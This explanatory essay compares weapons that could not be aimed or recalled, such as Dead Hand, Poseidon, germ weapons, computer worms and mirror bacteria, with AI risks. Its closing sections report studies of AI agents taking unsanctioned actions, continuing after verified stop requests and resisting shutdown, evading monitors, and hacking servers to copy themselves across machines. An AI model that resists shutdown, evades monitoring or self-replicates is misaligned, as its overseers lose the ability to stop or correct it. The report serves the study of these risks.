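The Soviet Union came closest to building Kahn's Doomsday Machine. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leaders in Moscow before they could order it. Perimeter was partially automatic and went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped perfect it.

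Perimeter used command rockets that flew over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order by radio. Blair reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one missile launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In a war, the order would have gone to the modern intercontinental missiles, which could have launched without any action by their local crews.

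Accounts disagree about how much the system left for people to decide. In Blair's version, the general staff had to activate it in advance by sending it part of the unlock codes. If its instruments then detected both nuclear explosions and a break in communications, the system put together a launch order by itself. A small team was present only to carry out some mechanical steps.

In other accounts, the people on duty make the final decision to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system. He says duty officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets if three conditions were met: permission from the leadership, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and the loss of all communications. An account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* also leaves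 the choice to whoever is on duty, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

Former Soviet officials also contradicted each other about whether an automatic trigger for the command rockets went into service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with them. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored a trigger that would launch the rockets when sensors detected light, shock or radiation, but had found it too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing it. Several other interviewees said that it did go into service, to be switched on only in a crisis.

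If Danilevich was right, the Soviet Union gave up a fully automatic doomsday system because it feared losing control. That is the kind of precedent optimists about AI would hope to find, but the Soviet Union lost very little by removing the most dangerous part of the system, because an officer in a bunker could guarantee retaliation nearly as well as a sensor.

The officer is also a rather weak safeguard, because he would be cut off from his superiors while his instruments indicated that his country was under nuclear attack. RAND analysts treat a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. But leaders who trust the system have less reason to launch in a hurry on an ambiguous radar reading, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they wait and are killed.

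Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter would fire ordinary missiles at an enemy. The Soviets also kept it secret, so it could hardly deter anyone. The United States had a less automatic arrangement for the same problem. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

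### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Poseidon is a very large Russian torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. Burevestnik is a cruise missile that also runs on a reactor, which gives it an almost unlimited range in principle. Russia presents both as ways around American missile defences.

In October 2025, Russia announced successful tests of both. Its top general said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. A week later, President Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had started up. Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a Burevestnik launch on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, but most of the details come from Russian statements.

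Some people believe that Poseidon carries a cobalt bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Strangelove is back*, posted soon after Russian television showed plans of the torpedo in 2015, says that it "seems to contain a C-bomb". The plans did not mention cobalt. They described a weapon that would create wide zones of radioactive contamination on an enemy's coast, unfit for military or economic activity for a long time. A large ordinary nuclear warhead exploding in shallow water beside a port would do much of that by throwing up radioactive water and mud. So there is no good public evidence of a cobalt payload. Such evidence would contradict the claim that no state has built a salted bomb.

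Even without cobalt, Poseidon's designers seem to have wanted contamination that nobody could confine. Russia could steer the torpedo to a particular harbour, but wind and currents would spread the radioactivity. It is not publicly known whether a crew could recall the torpedo, but doing so would be difficult while it was running deep, because radio waves travel poorly through seawater.

Russia continued the Burevestnik programme even after the weapon had probably killed Russian specialists. In August 2019, an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists. American officials concluded that the team had been trying to recover a Burevestnik from the seabed after an earlier failed test.

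The United States once worked on a similar missile under Project Pluto. Engineers ran reactor-powered engines on the ground in 1961 and 1964, and then the government cancelled the work. Ballistic missiles could reach the same targets sooner and for less money. Lack of control also counted against the missile, since nobody had found a safe place to fly an unshielded reactor.

Russia also had more than enough ballistic missiles to overwhelm American defences, so Poseidon and Burevestnik add little to what it could already destroy. This is some evidence against the view that governments build uncontrollable weapons only when they are militarily useful. Russia's leaders may want these weapons because they fear future defences, or because the weapons frighten people and give Russia something to bargain with.

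### What separates the built from the unbuilt?

| Weapon | What its user lacked | What it promised | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas from cylinders | Aim, safety from blowback | A way to break the trench deadlock | Built and used it, then improved its aim with shells |
| Unanchored sea mines | Aim, recall, safety from blowback | A cheap threat to stronger fleets | Built them and agreed a one-hour limit with large gaps |
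| Anti-personnel landmines | Choice of victim, quick recall | Cheap defence of a long frontier | Built them; over 160 states gave them up, and five of these withdrew |
| Nuclear ballistic missiles | Recall | Fast retaliation that is hard to stop | Built them with controls before launch and none after |
| Perimeter | Recall and, on some accounts, a human decision | Retaliation after the leaders' deaths | Built it, probably with a person in the final step |
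| Poseidon | Confined fallout, perhaps recall | A strike that missile defences can't stop | Russia built and tested it |
| Burevestnik | Safety from its own reactor | A strike from any direction | Russia built and tested it |
| Project Pluto missile | Safety from its own reactor | A strike that air defences can't stop | The United States tested engines, then cancelled it |
| Radiological weapons | Full aim | Contaminated ground that an enemy must avoid | Three states tested prototypes, then dropped them |
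| Salted bombs | Aim, recall, safety from blowback | Little that other nuclear weapons lacked | No state is known to have built one |

Whether a weapon could be aimed or recalled does not predict whether states built it. Its usefulness is a better predictor, though an imperfect one. Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar conclusion from a much longer list of weapons. They find that military value matters most to whether states want limits, and that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. They note that nuclear weapons cause more suffering and kill more civilians than chemical weapons, but are so effective that the states which have them won't give them up.

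Where the harm falls also matters. Drifting mines mostly threatened neutral sailors, and landmines kill civilians long after the soldiers have left. Gas did blow back on the troops who released it, but a commander could hope to avoid this by waiting for a better wind. None of the weapons that states built was certain, by its own effects, to kill the people who ordered it. Szilard's worldwide cobalt bomb would have killed them, and that may be a second reason nobody wanted it.

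Governments usually built the weapon and then added whatever controls were easy to add, such as a timer, a lock or an officer in a bunker. They seldom faced a choice between a fully controlled weapon and none. They went without controls that threatened the weapon's main purpose, such as a way to recall missiles. An AI developer who follows this pattern will resist any safeguard that makes the product much less useful.

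However, none of these weapons can multiply. Gas disperses, missiles land, and a minefield gains no new mines after soldiers lay it. A government could assume that the damage had some upper limit, but it would have much less reason to assume this about something that copies itself.

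## Have scientists and states held back from things that copy themselves?

A cobalt bomb releases its fallout once, after which the amount of cobalt-60 can only shrink. A germ or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can start from a single copy and do most of its damage weeks later, in places its user never intended. Germs and worms are the closest precedents for self-replicating AI, meaning an AI system that sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

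Scientists and states have held back in some cases but not in others. The United States gave up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly made contagious ones. States have also released computer worms, but biologists have twice held back from experiments that frightened them.

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes. If it is 2, one case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of infection. An outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.9 dies out after about ten cases in total (1 divided by 1 − 0.9). The number depends on people's immunity and behavior, so whoever releases a germ can't simply choose it and may not know whether it is above or below one. Defenders can lower it, though. If each smallpox case would infect five people in a population with no immunity, making just over four in five people immune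 is enough to end the spread.

### Germs as weapons

The American biological arsenal of the late 1960s contained two lethal agents for use against people, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. Three others, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, would have made people ill without killing most of them. None of the five passes readily between people, so an attack would mainly have harmed those who breathed in the original cloud. But contamination could last for decades. Gruinard, a Scottish island where Britain tested anthrax bombs in 1942 and 1943, stayed closed until 1990.

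The arsenal also held two fungi for destroying crops, wheat stem rust and rice blast. These do spread by themselves, because the wind carries their spores from field to field. The United States stockpiled the rust even though it grew a great deal of wheat itself, perhaps because Soviet fields were an ocean away.

When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he told the public that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. His decision gives optimists about AI some support, since he already had the weapons and gave lack of control as a reason to get rid of them, but his description fits smallpox much better than it fits anthrax or most of the American stockpile.

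Control was a real concern, but Nixon had other reasons to give up biological weapons, and he could spare them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for an immediate policy review that spring, according to the U.S. State Department's collection of official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Chemical and biological weapons had become controversial at home and abroad. Advisers doubted that the army could rely on germs, which take days to work and depend on the weather. American nuclear weapons could deter an enemy from using germs first, which was the purpose of the lethal stock. Officials also realised that cheap biological weapons would mostly help countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones.

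The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and then enlarged its secret programme. It prepared weapons from smallpox and plague, both of which can spread between people. Russia has kept most of the military records closed, so outsiders know about the planners' reasoning mainly from people who worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the planners reserved contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities. Nearer the front, they would have used agents that did not spread, because Soviet soldiers might enter the area next. If he is right, the planners understood that they could not control a contagious agent and thought distance would protect the Soviet Union. This was reckless, because an airline passenger can carry such a disease across an ocean before feeling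 ill, although the Soviet Union could at least vaccinate its own people against smallpox.

The Soviet Union kept working on smallpox and anthrax as weapons after outbreaks of both were linked to its programme. In 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, after a research ship had sailed near a Soviet test site. Ten people fell ill and three died before quarantine and mass vaccination stopped the spread. A former Soviet general later said that a weapons test had caused the outbreak. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The victims did not infect anyone else, so no quarantine was needed to end that outbreak.

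### Computer worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly and harmlessly, to show how poor security was. The worm could check whether a machine already had a copy, which would have limited the number of copies. Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he made some copies ignore it. Strategic Air Command had refused to put a self-destruct mechanism in its missiles for much the same reason, fearing that opponents might use it.

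Morris badly underestimated how often copies would reach machines that already had one. Within hours, thousands of computers were running so many copies that they became useless. A friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then on the internet, though this is little more than a guess. American government auditors put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris had wanted to control his program and had even tried to recall it, so good intentions are not much of a safeguard against programs that copy themselves.

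NotPetya was a weapon released on 27 June 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through widely used accounting software, scrambled their data, and spread through company networks to offices abroad. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. The following February, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" in a statement quoted by The Japan Times (2018). Canada and Australia joined the accusation, while Russian officials denied involvement, as eWeek reported.

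The White House put the damage from NotPetya at billions of dollars, and a former White House official later confirmed an estimate of more than 10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost 300 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's claim that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably reflects infected machines more than money, because Maersk, the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx together reported losses of about 1.5 billion dollars. The worm hit its presumed target hardest but also did enormous damage elsewhere.

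NotPetya also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks. NotPetya's makers already had a warning of how far a worm could spread. Six weeks earlier, WannaCry, a worm that the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher accidentally found a way to stop it.

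States did not give up self-spreading code after NotPetya. In October 2017, a worm called Bad Rabbit struck Ukraine and Russia, and most of its victims were in Russia. Britain later attributed both Bad Rabbit and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. Just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, attackers whom researchers link to Russia released a data-destroying program with a component that copied it to other machines. The component spread only within the victims' local networks, which suggests that its makers wanted more control than they had with NotPetya.

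Stuxnet was an earlier example of such limits. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It had an expiry date and did its damage only when it found particular industrial equipment, but it still infected about 100,000 computers. As with sea mines and nuclear weapons, the makers added controls that left the weapon useful. These controls are easier to trust in a worm, which follows fixed instructions, than in an AI agent that can work out a new approach when something blocks the old one.

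### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists did better in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

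In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but there is no well-known case of anyone defying it.

The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed on stricter rules for experiments they judged more dangerous. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets or specially built rooms. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants kept a few experiments off limits, including some with DNA from very dangerous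 microbes. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared.

The pause was easy to keep. It lasted about seven months, so nobody had to give up a career. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money. No company was yet selling anything made this way. Genentech, the first big company in the field, started in 1976, and insulin from modified bacteria reached American patients in 1982. If a similar letter had called for a pause in 1982, investors and patients would have had much more to lose.

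It did not bind military programmes either. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building an organisation that would apply the new genetics to weapons.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not turn an existing bacterium into one, because thousands of parts would have to reverse at once.

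In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned against it in *Science*. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, begins with the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that normally trigger important immune responses. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and immune defences usually clear them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply in people, animals and plants.

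Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can already live on these. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

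They also explain why containment would not be enough. Designers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Once a version with the safeguard existed, someone else could remove it or repeat the work without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

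Adamala and colleagues saw only limited benefits to weigh against these risks. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and mirror bacteria might manufacture them cheaply, but chemists can make such molecules in other ways. The group therefore opposed creating mirror organisms, or complete sets of mirror genes or proteins that would bring scientists close to creating one. It did not ask for new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules.

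The most prominent critic is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu (2025) accepts that scientists should not create dangerous organisms but thinks it is too early to restrict the research. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. He adds that bacteria contain sugars whose handedness is less uniform, so the immune system might detect a mirror bacterium more readily than single mirror proteins. He compares a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

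Zhu would wait until someone first assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. He expects governments to have time to act after that, because making a mirror version would be much harder. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think that rules which adapt as science advances offer little protection. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, they argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Their objection is weaker against Zhu than against someone who would wait for an actual mirror cell. The main disagreement is over how long it would take to get from the ordinary cell to a mirror organism. Zhu's plan would fail if, for example, that step took three years and treaties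 and laws took ten.

Other biologists fall between these positions. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, doubt that immune systems would be completely defenceless, because the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of mirror-form amino acids and a vaccine based on that capsule produced antibodies. They still conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits, and add that laboratories with the strictest containment would be impractical for making drug ingredients in bulk. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, want a more nuanced debate about the technologies that come before mirror life. Two of the five had signed the *Science* warning, so agreement that nobody should build the organism does not settle where the research should stop.

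Scientists can investigate some of this without building anything dangerous. The review *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which would mimic the difficulty mirror bacteria would have finding food in our world.

So far, researchers and funders have shown more restraint than the law requires. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers signed an appeal against creating mirror life. Scientists involved in the warning said in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody who still had this as a long-term goal. Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to ECOticias.

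Official bodies have mostly given advice. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, distinguishes useful mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself. It suggests a limit on the length of mirror DNA that would leave short strands available for drug research. In its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life and possible catastrophic harm, but it issued no ban. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

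The United States has gone further by barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work (that would take a new law), and it exempts most research done purely on computers. It should take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

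As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The article also reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

### Who held back, and what it cost them

| Case | Expected benefit | Who could do it | Did people accept the danger beforehand? | What happened |
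|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Little that nuclear weapons did not offer | A few states | Yes, but the main agents were not contagious | Government destroyed them |
| Soviet smallpox and plague weapons | Mass casualties in distant countries | A few states | Yes, but planners counted on distance | Government built them secretly |
| Morris worm | A demonstration of weak security | Many skilled programmers | Its author did not expect the damage | Author released it and failed to recall it |
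| State computer worms | Cheap damage to an enemy | Many states | Yes, by 2017 | States released them, sometimes with limits |
| Recombinant DNA | Knowledge, and later valuable drugs | Relatively few laboratories | Many suspected danger, without proof | Scientists paused, then adopted graded rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Drug ingredients that chemists can make in other ways | Nobody yet | Most specialists who have spoken publicly, though some dispute its size or urgency | Researchers and funders held back, with few binding rules |

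Accepting the danger early makes it easier to hold back. Imperiale and Casadevall contrast mirror life with research that makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. A fierce debate over that research began only after laboratories had produced bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. By then there were results to publish and research programmes to defend. But Soviet planners and the makers of NotPetya had seen what contagion could do and still went ahead, because they wanted to hurt an enemy and expected most of the harm to fall on somebody else.

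The number of people or groups able to make something that copies itself matters because a single release can undo everyone else's restraint. In 1988, one student released the Morris worm. No one can make mirror bacteria yet, but BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's warning that further progress could make them cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the number of people who might try. Kalra and colleagues think that someone might go ahead because they reject the warnings, believe they can manage the risk, or want a weapon they imagine they can control. AI developers could easily make the first two mistakes without wanting to harm anyone.

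The mirror-life case is the most encouraging, because scientists gave up a goal that some of them had cherished, and did so before anyone was close to reaching it. But mirror life, like the cobalt bomb, offers little that people can't get more safely by other means. Self-replicating AI is more like recombinant DNA, because the ability to install and run software on another machine is useful in ordinary computing work. Biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research gave way to rules within a year, and the rules were loosened as the feared hazards failed to appear. We therefore don't know whether scientists and companies would have stopped again if the danger had turned out to be real once companies had insulin made this way to sell.

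## Which AI capabilities could not be aimed or recalled?

As far as the public knows, no AI system of late 2026 shares all three defects of Szilard's worldwide cobalt bomb, which its owner could not have aimed, recalled or survived. But AI agents sometimes stray from their tasks, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. AI systems have also copied themselves between computers, though only in tests researchers set up for the purpose.

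### Agents that stray from their task

Programmers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model that scores well may still not behave quite as they wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls systems misaligned when they pursue goals different from human intentions. In a common form of misalignment, a system finds an unexpected way to follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests.

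Wind always carries fallout off course, whereas an AI agent usually does roughly what its user asked. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security exercise, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Even a low failure rate matters when companies run the same model many thousands of times, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses.

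Some models act against human intent more often than others, and differences in ability don't fully explain it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on motives that conflict with human intent, capability to do harm, and ability to escape a monitor's notice. They multiplied the scores, so a low score on any one makes the result low. For example, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 multiply to 0.064. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the agent achieved a harmful goal and a monitoring model missed it.

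The total score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. Some agreement was likely because Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same components as the score. Their comparison of two models is more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the models' different scores for evading the monitor.

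A system that strays is a much smaller problem if somebody can stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that combines how severe the harm is with how hard it is to interrupt. A minor fault that people can easily correct is a "deviation". Loss of control is "bounded" if the harm is severe but people can end it, and "strict" if they can't.

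### Requests to stop

The simplest way to recall an AI agent is to tell it to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents working on computing tasks, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and had a model respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The 63,000 trials combined seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cutting points.

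The models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest failure rate, 11.7 per cent on the second set. Four of the seven models had failure rates of 1.1 per cent or less on both sets and always complied in the developer sessions.

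Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When Kimi was told in a different request that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it replied that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. Such replies suggest that some of this behaviour comes from training models to finish their tasks and doesn't require anything like a wish to survive. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, and many of the models that carried on gave no reason.

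Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the second set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent, and that of Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also placed false stop requests in files that the agents read. The correct response was to carry on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

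If a model readily stops for anyone, it is easy to sabotage, but if it resists requests to stop, it may fail to stop for its own operator. Strategic Air Command faced the same dilemma with its missiles, and the digital signature serves a similar purpose to Frankel's secret code. The good results with the signature suggest that an off switch need not make an agent much less useful.

In the trials on the two sets of tasks, the models responded to recorded histories, and nobody carried out the commands they issued. We therefore can't tell from the results how long an agent would have kept going, or what it would have done if the operator had tried again.

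Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had earlier tested whether models would actively resist shutdown rather than just ignore a request. They gave models a series of questions and warned them that asking for the next one would start a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. A philosophical critique, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also doubts that the findings support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

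In both studies, the researchers could still have switched off the computer. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on machines they own or rent, and can stop an agent there without its cooperation. They cannot do this to a working copy on somebody else's machine.

### What self-replication takes

To replicate, an AI system first has to obtain computing power, by paying for it or taking over someone else's machine. It must then transfer its weights, a set of files that can exceed 100 gigabytes, and start the copy with the software a model needs to run. Finally, the copy has to keep running when a bill comes due or the machine's owner tries to remove it.

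RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests these steps separately with 86 tasks in 20 families. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. The success rate on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

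A 60 per cent success rate on the component tasks implies a much lower chance of completing the whole process. A system that completed each of four independent steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI therefore uses RepliBench mainly to rule out self-replication. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement at the time that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

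### Palisade's test of the whole process

Air and colleagues tested the whole process for Palisade Research, an AI safety group, and published the results in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there, then left the agent to work alone. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their developers don't give them access to their own weights. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure only the skills needed for replication.

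Many runs ended early because the model refused the task. Palisade's headline success rates leave these runs out, which makes a large difference for some models.

| Model | What it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
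| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

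Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Much of that improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the server in 86 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 16 per cent. Opus 4.6 was much better at getting the copy to run, a task engineers do every day with models they are allowed to install.

The refusals were a weak safeguard because they were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs in the first stage of the experiment, none in the second and 78 per cent in the third. Air and colleagues add that anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its safety training.

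They also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B, the small model in the last row of the table, on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers ended the experiment. Such a chain is therefore possible, though most attempts would probably break off earlier. When the larger Qwen3.5-122B tried to continue from existing copies in a separate experiment, it succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent of those it did not refuse at the third.

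### How far could copies spread?

Palisade's researchers made the targets easy to attack. They built each server with one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and they told the agent which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

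Suitable machines are also scarce. Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end AI chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, while the smaller Qwen3.6 models need one chip at $1 to $2 an hour. A person who wants to run a copy can afford that, but a copy that spreads by breaking into servers has to find machines that already contain such chips, and few servers on the internet do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, and they expect this obstacle to shrink as capable models get smaller and AI chips become more common.

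O'Reilly argued that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. That is true in an ordinary office, but a server with AI chips often belongs to an organisation that works with AI, where, as Air and colleagues point out, large transfers are routine.

Copies multiply only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before it is removed. Suppose an attempt takes 50 minutes, about the average for a step in Palisade's chain according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Suppose also that each copy survives for ten days, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy could then make about 290 attempts, so the copies would multiply if more than one attempt in 290 succeeded. If defenders removed each copy within a day, more than one in 29 would have to succeed.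 These figures strongly favor the copies by assuming that they never run out of suitable machines, but the comparison shows how much quick detection would help.

Palisade's public simulator uses the same assumption and gives a figure of 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus. The researchers call this an upper limit, but it is too high even as an upper limit for the system they tested, because the simulator seems to give every copy Opus's success rate. The copies that Opus installed were Qwen models, which succeeded much less often.

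### Ability and tendency

The models in Palisade's study copied themselves because researchers told them to. AISI said in its 2025 report that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, even though their ability to replicate had risen sharply.

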